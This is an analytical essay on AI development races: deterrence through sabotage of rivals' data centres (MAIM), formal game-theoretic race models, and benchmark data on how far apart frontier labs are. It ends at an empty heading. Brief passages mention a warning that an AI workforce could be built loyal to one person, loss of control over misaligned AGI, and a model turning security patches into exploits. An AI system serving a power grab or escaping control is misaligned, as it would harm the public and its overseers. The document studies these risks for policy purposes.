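Brundage's paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, thinks the most likely path from this race to war is a preventive attack by a state that expects its rival to win. Mueller stresses that the decision to attack would depend on what leaders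 believe about AGI, whether or not they are right.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the extreme version of this fear, in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against any opponent. They doubt this is possible but note that rivals might still fear it. A rival might doubt that such an advantage can exist, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival.

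These doubts combine, because the probabilities of the three steps are multiplied together. Suppose a government would lose 100 if all three steps happened, and would lose 20 by launching an attack that was certain to prevent them. If it thinks each step is 90 percent likely given the ones before, it expects to lose about 73 by waiting, so it attacks. If it thinks each is 50 percent likely, it expects to lose 12.5, so it waits. The United States could therefore prevent an attack without removing every fear.

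A promise of restraint from the United States is still hard to believe, because the country would be making the promise before it had the power to break it safely. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war. Patell and Guest add that a penalty for breaking the promise might look large now but trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. So they also consider measures that would make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult or impossible, though some of these require technology that does not exist yet.

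Fearon argues in the 2025 collection that AGI is unlikely to give any state such an advantage over a nuclear power. An attacker trying to disarm one would need thousands of steps to work on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test them together, while the defender could keep changing how it protects its weapons. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, which the side willing to run more risk wins. A large lead in AI would therefore matter much less in a nuclear crisis.

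Fearon's argument gives a well-informed government a strong reason not to attack, but it is less reassuring about a government that has been misled about what AI can do. But Mueller notes that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it. A state that expects to catch up has little reason to risk a war, so the danger of war depends on both the size of the lead and how long it seems likely to last.

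In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about who is ahead is more dangerous than the capabilities themselves. She would prefer a fast race in which governments can observe one another's progress, because it would shorten the period in which they might misjudge each other. Brundage considers speed itself a danger, because governments and companies need time to agree on safety standards and ways to verify them. The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Kreps assumes a moderate level of openness. A fast, secret race would create both the uncertainty she fears and the shortage of time that concerns Brundage.

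### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all intellectual tasks, and the argument has four steps:

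1. A state that builds superintelligence alone threatens its rivals' survival, whether it controls the system or loses control of it.
2. The project needs large data centres, which are difficult to protect.
3. Rivals can therefore sabotage it, secretly at first and openly if that fails.
4. Each state expects its own attempt to fail, so none of them tries.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as an alternative to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They argue that China could see such a project by satellite and would not wait for the United States to finish it. They also reject a voluntary halt, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

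Under MAIM, as with nuclear weapons, deterrence depends on each state's ability to hurt the other, so the two do not need equally good AI. A state that is a year behind could still deter the leader if it could reliably disrupt the leader's project. The proposal therefore supports a balance of vulnerability, which could exist under either parity or a clear lead.

The nuclear comparison fails because a state with a secure second strike can wait until its enemy attacks, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it has to act before its rival finishes building the AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AI race, assumes that the loser has no second strike, so nuclear-style deterrence fails. A government that must act early must also act on incomplete information.

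MAIM depends on states being able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections and clear warnings about what would trigger a response. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND and Perry World House collection, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so an inspector would have to see a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Without inspections, rivals may attack on a mistaken suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's theory of secret arming.

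Better defences could also undermine the arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. But companies have good reasons to protect their computers from criminals, and this could make a rival government think its threat was weakening.

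The threat may also lack credibility. An open attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. A government might accept that risk to prevent its own destruction, but if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a rival's superintelligence would not pose that danger. The threat of sabotage would then be less credible, but also less necessary. Even so, *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence has an advantage over an unrestrained race, because it slows down both sides.

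### Several matched companies or one leader

The number of AI companies is separate from the gap in power between them, as it is with great powers. People who argue for competition usually assume both that there are several developers and that they are closely matched, so that each can check the others.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make one version of the case for balance in a draft about superintelligent AI systems rather than companies. They suppose that each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. With one dominant system, humanity would have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. With many systems, about a tenth would share human values and could bargain on humanity's behalf. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this works only if lasting conflict among the systems is rare, because the fighting could harm people.

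The argument for balance among AI companies is that evenly matched competitors could detect a dangerous failure at one of them, limit the damage, and resist an attempt to seize power. In a footnote, Fearon cites a 2025 warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that the leader of an AI project might build an AI workforce loyal to one person. Leaders who tried this would face fewer obstacles if their company had no close competitor.

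A smaller gap does not guarantee several strong developers. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful AI system can permanently shut out the second if it can prepare an attack before the second has arrived and prepared a defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. A system that is 15 days behind is ready after 18 days and survives, but one that is 60 days behind is too late. If the defence takes longer to prepare than the attack, the second system loses even with no delay. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence may well take longer, since an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed.

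The case for a single leader, or very few, is that a company with a secure lead has less reason to hurry. Brundage argues that competition already pushes companies to cut corners on safety. A smaller group of companies would also find it easier to agree on standards. Two companies have one relationship to manage, while five have ten, and any one of the five can break a common agreement.

The argument for a clear leader assumes that the leader feels secure and uses its freedom well. A company that is far ahead of its domestic competitors may still worry about China, or about investors who want faster growth. It could also become harder to control. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A government can put more pressure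 on a company when it has other suppliers. It can use that pressure to enforce safety rules, but also to punish a company for refusing a harmful request.

The two cases also rest on different assumptions about how disasters happen. Suppose each company has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure, and the failures are independent:

| Number of companies | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
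|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Having more AI companies is safer if the rest can contain one company's failure, but more dangerous if a single failure is enough for a disaster, even before competition leads any of them to take extra risks. If all the companies use similar methods with the same flaw, they may fail together, so adding companies brings little protection.

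### Where the comparison with states fails

The theories that parity deters war and that it encourages war both assume anarchy. They apply less to companies, which are subject to courts and regulators and mostly don't attack one another whatever their relative capabilities. The bargaining view's explanation for conflict is also partly weakened for companies, because a court can enforce a contract that two states would have to take on trust.

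But courts solve the commitment problem only for agreements they are willing to enforce. Competition law may forbid companies to agree on a slower pace of development, and a voluntary pledge to pause may not bind anyone. No court could reliably make both a Chinese and an American company comply. Segal adds that leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do. The bargaining view is therefore still useful for agreements about safety, even if it explains little about ordinary commercial disputes.

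Companies also hold no territory and cannot lawfully wage war. This weakens the argument that parity makes rivals cautious, because that argument relies on the losses war would bring. A company that releases a model too early does not risk an army or a capital city, and other people may suffer most of the harm. The argument that parity is dangerous holds up better, because both sides can be tempted by a victory within reach even without armies. Its claim that the weaker side gives way is less convincing, since a company that is far behind can keep competing on price or in a smaller market.

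In the bargaining model, the range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 1. Racing costs each of them 0.01 and costs the public 0.3. An agreement to slow down would save society 0.32, but only 0.02 of that would go to the companies. If each overestimated its chance of winning by just two percentage points, no division of the market would satisfy both. This strengthens the view that the terms and costs of a bargain matter more than the balance. It also suggests making companies pay for more of the harm they cause, a remedy that doesn't require changing the balance.

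The balance also changes faster in AI than between states. Gibler found that the balance between two states rarely changes much, so he doubted that it could explain when they fight. On LiveBench, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 15 to 3 percent within a year. If companies' relative positions change as quickly, this part of the common-cause view does not apply to them, and researchers could check whether companies behave differently as the gaps between them narrow and widen.

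Rapid change also makes promises less reliable, because a company that agrees to terms while it is behind may be ahead a few months later. This strengthens the bargaining view and the part of power transition theory that concerns overtaking. But if leads are short, a company that falls behind can expect to catch up, so it has less reason to take desperate risks. A brief lead is worth such risks only if it could become permanent, for example because the leader's AI speeds up its own development.

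The rest of the common-cause view may fit companies better than states. Like new neighbouring states, AI companies develop under similar conditions. They buy similar chips, use similar methods and compete for the same investors. An investment boom could bring several companies to the frontier together and also push each to release products sooner. Closely matched companies would then take more risks, even if being closely matched did not cause them to.

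Finally, an AI accident at one company can harm everyone, including its competitors. War can also hurt neutral countries, but a government has to decide to start a war. Nobody has to decide to cause an accident, so the fear of retaliation cannot prevent one. This further weakens the view that parity keeps the peace, but it also limits the case for preponderance, because a dominant company can have an accident too.

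A shared danger could strengthen the bargaining view by giving every company a reason to accept limits. How much they would accept depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. They fear that officials in an AI race could reason the same way and accept a chance of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI. If company leaders thought like this, a shared danger would not be enough to make them slow down.

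## What race models say about closely matched developers

Economists, political scientists and philosophers have built mathematical models of AI races that make the arguments for balance and for a clear leader more precise. The models show what rational developers would do under stated assumptions, not what real companies do. Researchers have also begun to run such races with people and language models as players, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Comparing the models shows which assumptions matter, since parity is the most dangerous condition in the earliest model but the condition in which developers can hold back together in one from September 2026.

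### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could finish without any precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

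A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Teams do not care who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities and the gap between the top two is D, the leader wins with a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. The follower can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own safety level below s − D. Because a team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, overtaking gives the follower an expected payoff below s − D, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)s. Staying behind is at least as good as long as s is no higher than D/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

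With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.2. The follower could win by dropping to 0.1, but it can already expect 0.1 by losing, which is half of 0.2. Other gaps give these results:

| Gap between the top two | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Leader's safety if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
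| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 0.5 | 50% |

Parity is therefore the worst case. Two equal teams take no precautions if they mind losing at all. The leader creates the danger by cutting its safety precautions to keep the follower from overtaking it. This is a formal version of Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives the leader time for safety, and both assume that the leader will use that time well.

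Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in this version of the model because it narrows the gap between the top two teams. Suppose that enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The average gap between the top two is about 0.17 with two teams and 0.08 with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 83 to 92 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result from a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: when an industry with fixed resources splits into more companies, it puts more of those resources into speed.

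Developers can also reduce the danger without changing the gap. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. A company then loses less if a rival wins, which has the same effect as lower enmity. Suppose the winner must donate half its profits in the example with a gap of 0.1. If the companies value the donations as much as their own profits, the leader's safety level doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If they consider a donation half as bad as a disaster, the safety level rises only to 0.3.

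This result fits the bargaining view, because better terms make the race safer even though the balance of power stays the same. Bova and colleagues also found that companies gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. But the promise has a commitment problem, because a company that won the race might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that are supposed to enforce it.

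### Luck and information about rivals

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Real research involves luck, so a team slightly behind may still finish first. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In its model, decisiveness measures how strongly small leads affect who wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent when it is 10, and almost always when it is 100.

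If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, equally capable states are still the most dangerous pair when capabilities are public, but both quickly become more careful as the outcome depends more on luck. Parity is therefore very dangerous only if a small lead is likely to decide the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results about fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could finish a bomb, and it began to favour speed over safety. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made losing the race look worse regardless of what the scientists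 knew.

The chance of disaster also depends on what developers know about their own and each other's capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2 have zero chance of disaster if neither knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. If capabilities are public, even a very capable leader takes risks when the follower is close.

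Emery-Xu and colleagues found that whether public or private information is safer depends on how much luck affects who wins. Public information can reveal a narrow gap, which makes both sides less careful, or a wide one, which lets them be more careful. In very decisive races, where even a small lead makes winning much more likely, the harm from revealing narrow gaps outweighs the benefit of revealing wide ones. In the example they plot, public information becomes safer once decisiveness falls below about 6. Benchmark scores that show how close a race is could therefore be harmful or helpful, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

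Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that both sides choose less safety if the loser can cause one too, by testing or releasing dangerous AI. Each side's precautions still hold it back in the race just as much, but they now reduce only part of the danger. For example, if neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the danger, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would have chosen if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless it would have taken every precaution in that case.

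### When the leader pauses and the follower races

A wide gap makes the leader more careful but may make the follower desperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies this possibility in a race for superintelligence between two states. Each state decides once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, the model assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

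They call pausing a moratorium, but a state that pauses can still win in their model. Pausing therefore means taking every precaution and accepting slower progress, which is closer to pacing than to a permanent ban.

The model has four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both would prefer a mutual pause, but each races if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races.
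- **Safe harmony:** both pause.

Which of them occurs depends mainly on the capability gap and the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

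| Cost of catastrophe | No gap (50%) | Gap of 0.2 (88%) | Gap of 0.5 (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

States preempt each other near parity because the choice to race or pause then has the largest effect on their odds of winning. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to 82 percent and the other's falls to 18 percent. When the gap between them is 0.5, the leader still wins 97 percent of the time if it pauses and the follower races, so it has little reason to give up safety by racing.

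The follower, by contrast, has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause and a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses, given a gap of 0.2. Since losing is worth nothing to it, it accepts the added danger of racing unless a catastrophe would be much worse than losing.

A gap can therefore be safer or more dangerous than parity, depending on whether equal states trust each other enough to pause. When a catastrophe is counted as a loss of 2, two equal states face no risk if they both pause and a 15 percent risk if they both race. With a gap of 0.2, the follower wins 38 percent of the time and fails in 15 percent of those wins, for a risk of about 6 percent.

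A smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier. Between equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable when the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.6. If the loser of the race gets 0.3 instead of nothing, this threshold falls to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has a similar effect, for the same reason that luck makes states more careful in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

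Hostility also affects what the follower does in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a wider gap increases the risk in this model when hostility is high and reduces it when hostility is low. Power transition theorists similarly expect a shift in power to be dangerous only when the challenger is dissatisfied.

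### Why shared ruin may not deter

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states pause if a catastrophe would be severe enough. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first version December 2025). In Tan's model, two equal rivals are close to deploying AGI, and each decides whether to go first. Deployment costs money but wins the prize if the AI is safe. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer the same ruin, whichever deployed it.

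A developer that compares going first with going second finds the same expected cost of ruin on both sides, so it cancels out. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share of the prize. Going first is better than going second once the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad ruin would be. But counting the risk of ruin, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than it costs on average:

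| Cost of ruin to each rival | Prize at which going first beats going second | Prize at which deployment is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the range between the last two columns the "suicide region". Rivals in this range deploy even though each expects to lose by doing so, because each would lose more if the other deployed first. A larger catastrophe widens the range but does not make either rival wait.

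Sharing the prize can close the gap between the point above which going first beats going second and the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile. If the follower gets 40 percent of the prize and ruin means a loss of 100, both points are at 62.5. As in Bova and colleagues' model, a better split of the benefits makes two equal rivals more careful.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each developer thinks it is the safer one. Suppose ruin would mean a loss of 100, and a company puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. Letting the rival go first would then add 10 to the company's expected loss. That equals the cost of deploying, so the company would go first for almost any prize. If both companies think this way, at least one of them is wrong about being safer.

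Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Misaligned AGI is AGI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their model, the rivals choose whether to race before the race begins. In Tan's model, a developer that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway, so waiting does not make anyone safer.

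That expectation makes sense only in a close race. If a company is so far ahead that it can delay and still deploy first, its delay does reduce the danger. Tan's model covers only equal rivals, so it does not show how quickly the problem would shrink as the gap widened.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

In 1985 and 1987, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers published models of races with repeated moves, in which companies observe each other's progress and the one that falls behind becomes discouraged. Companies in these models put in the most effort while the race is close, because a leader has less reason to hurry once its rival is discouraged. The extra effort may benefit the public when companies are developing a new drug, but in an AI race it could make a disaster more likely.

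Fudenberg and Koh (2026) added a shared disaster to this kind of race in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development in September 2026, they wanted to know when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two companies choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing means moving along the threshold at that speed.

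There is no risk of disaster while both companies are at or below the threshold. If the more capable one is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The race has no finish line or single prize. Until a disaster occurs, each company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate a and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate b.

Whether the companies can pace depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the threshold as a single constant rate of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh found two cut-offs:

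- Below (1 − g)(a − b), companies that are level on the threshold cannot keep pacing, and racing is an equilibrium, which means that neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

The lower cut-off comes from comparing racing together with pacing together. When both companies race instead of pace, each gains an extra (1 − g)a in profit growth from its own progress and loses (1 − g)b from its rival's. If the hazard is lower than the difference between these amounts, racing together pays better and pacing breaks down. The upper cut-off applies to a leader whose rival races regardless. Slowing down reduces that leader's growth by (1 − g)a without slowing its rival, so the leader slows down only if the hazard is higher still.

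Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5. The cut-offs are then 0.5 and 1.0, so at an effective hazard of 0.9, either racing or pacing is possible. If one unit of time is a year and the discount rate is the one Fudenberg and Koh use, level companies can expect total profits worth 0.40 times their current yearly profits if they pace, and 0.34 times if they race. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company slightly ahead of a rival that never stops racing does slightly worse if it slows down for a while than if it keeps racing.

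This middle range resembles the trust outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model. Faster progress on safety makes the range easier to escape. If g rises to 0.8 and the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the cut-offs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

When the companies pace, their behavior depends on whether they are level. A follower always races until it catches up. Its progress increases its profits without adding to the danger, which depends on the leader's capability. Catching up also creates the tie in which both companies can pace. If the follower slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for the tie and might race instead.

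The leader slows down or stops while the follower catches up, as long as it does not lose too much by waiting. Once they are level, either company could move ahead, but this would expose both to disaster, and the lead would last only until the rival caught up. The two companies can therefore stay together on the threshold. A leader far above the threshold may race forever, because it would have to wait a long time for safety research to catch up and would remain in danger in the meantime.

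In this model, the companies can settle into lasting restraint at parity. To reach parity, the leader has to give up its lead rather than use it to buy time for safety.

The agreement is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress. Developers often have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. In a second version of the race model, a company's progress becomes visible to its rival, and affects profits and danger, only after a fixed delay. A company can then race in secret and build a lead. When the rival notices, it may respond by racing, but it cannot erase the lead.

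For example, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers are unchanged, pacing can last only if the delay is at most about 0.6 units of time. A company that races secretly for that long gains a lead of 0.3. Pacing can last however long the delay is if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)a, but it cannot last even with a very short delay if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

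Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about companies that cannot restart development after stopping. In its model, a company has more reason to stop if its rival will see it stop and can then stop too. If the rival learns of the stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. No such equilibrium exists if each company sees the other's actions immediately. The outcome also depends on how confident each company is that the other is rational. When that confidence is low, they always race until disaster strikes.

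### Which assumptions reverse the verdict on parity

A race that consists of one decision gives equal rivals little reason for restraint, because neither can answer the other's choice. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model. Their numbers show how much it matters. When a catastrophe costs 1 and the loser gets nothing, two equal states have these payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
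|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.06, B 0.57 |
| **A races** | A 0.57, B 0.06 | A 0.28, B 0.28 |

If the two states choose only once, racing is better for each whatever the other does, so both race. This can change if they face the same choice repeatedly and each will race forever once the other has raced. A state that breaks the pause then gains 0.07 once and loses 0.22 or more in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least 25 percent, keeping the pause is better, so both states can hold back even though they are still evenly matched.

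The prize for coming first determines whether there will be another round. If the winner gains lasting control over its rivals, the loser cannot punish it afterwards, so the threat that sustained the pause disappears. If AI instead produces a series of products with temporary leads, companies have many chances to respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can pace themselves when they are level partly because neither can win outright, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot, because a single win decides the whole contest.

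Transparency has opposite effects in the two models because it reveals different things. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make one choice, so learning that the gap is narrow can only frighten the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Real evaluators would probably reveal both. Companies could become more anxious on learning that they are level, but be reassured on learning that neither is speeding up. Whether the evaluators' reports help would depend on whether the companies had some understanding about limiting their pace that the reports could help enforce.

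Shared harm restrains a developer only if holding back reduces the danger. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the danger because an equal rival will deploy anyway, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter a developer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down makes both companies safer while the follower catches up, so greater danger makes pacing more attractive. The companies in this model care only about the profits they would lose in a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to the public, they would pace in more circumstances, whether they started level or with one ahead.

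## How closely matched AI developers have behaved

Models of AI races make conflicting predictions about whether closely matched developers cut safety or jointly show restraint. There is some evidence from how the leading companies have behaved since 2024, and from experiments in which people or language models play a simplified race.

### How close the companies are

The leading AI model seldom keeps its lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) tracks which model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by the middle of 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks.

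The leading company changes less often than the leading model. A later table from Epoch AI also lists 17 changes, but in eight of them a company overtook its own earlier model. OpenAI took first place with o1-mini on September 12, 2024, and led for all but 39 days of the next 21 months. Google led on those 39 days. Anthropic took first place with Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026.

The same table shows how far apart the companies were at the start of August 2026. The last column converts points into months at a rate of 14 points a year, which is how fast the best score has risen since September 2024.

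| Company and its best model | Score | 90% range | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
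| DeepSeek, V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 152.2–156.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 152.1–156.6 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 152.4–155.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI were at parity if parity means a gap of less than a month, but all eight companies were if it means a gap of less than eight months.

Even the order of the top two is uncertain. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. It calculates all the scores together, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested that model. In November 2026, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

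### What public scores leave out

Public scores can understate a company's position because they cover only the models it has released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index for the last 16 days before that release, although OpenAI probably already had a better model. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress of this kind also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other to slow down.

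The scores can also overstate how good a company's models are, because developers publish some of the results that go into the index and may choose favorable ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

The ranking is different for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other company, yet its best model was almost seven months behind in the table above. Google also needs that capacity for search, advertising and cloud customers, so it could not use all of it to catch up.

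Staff numbers are harder to interpret, because two companies with nearly equal models can be organized very differently. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. A count of researchers is also a poor guide to how much research a company can do, because software now does some of the research. By October, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month.

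Gaps in particular skills can be wider than the general index suggests. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, whereas in May it had found an average gap of four months on the general index. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

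### Safety policies that mention competitors

Two companies have safety policies that take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities, has included such a provision since April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

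In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic's rule fits the claim that parity creates pressure, because it makes restraint depend on the size of the lead. The rule closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. OpenAI's provision depends on a rival's actions rather than its closeness, so a company a year behind could trigger it by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

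Both policies show that the companies expect competition to make safety harder to maintain, but they aren't evidence that either company has released a less safe model because a rival was close.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

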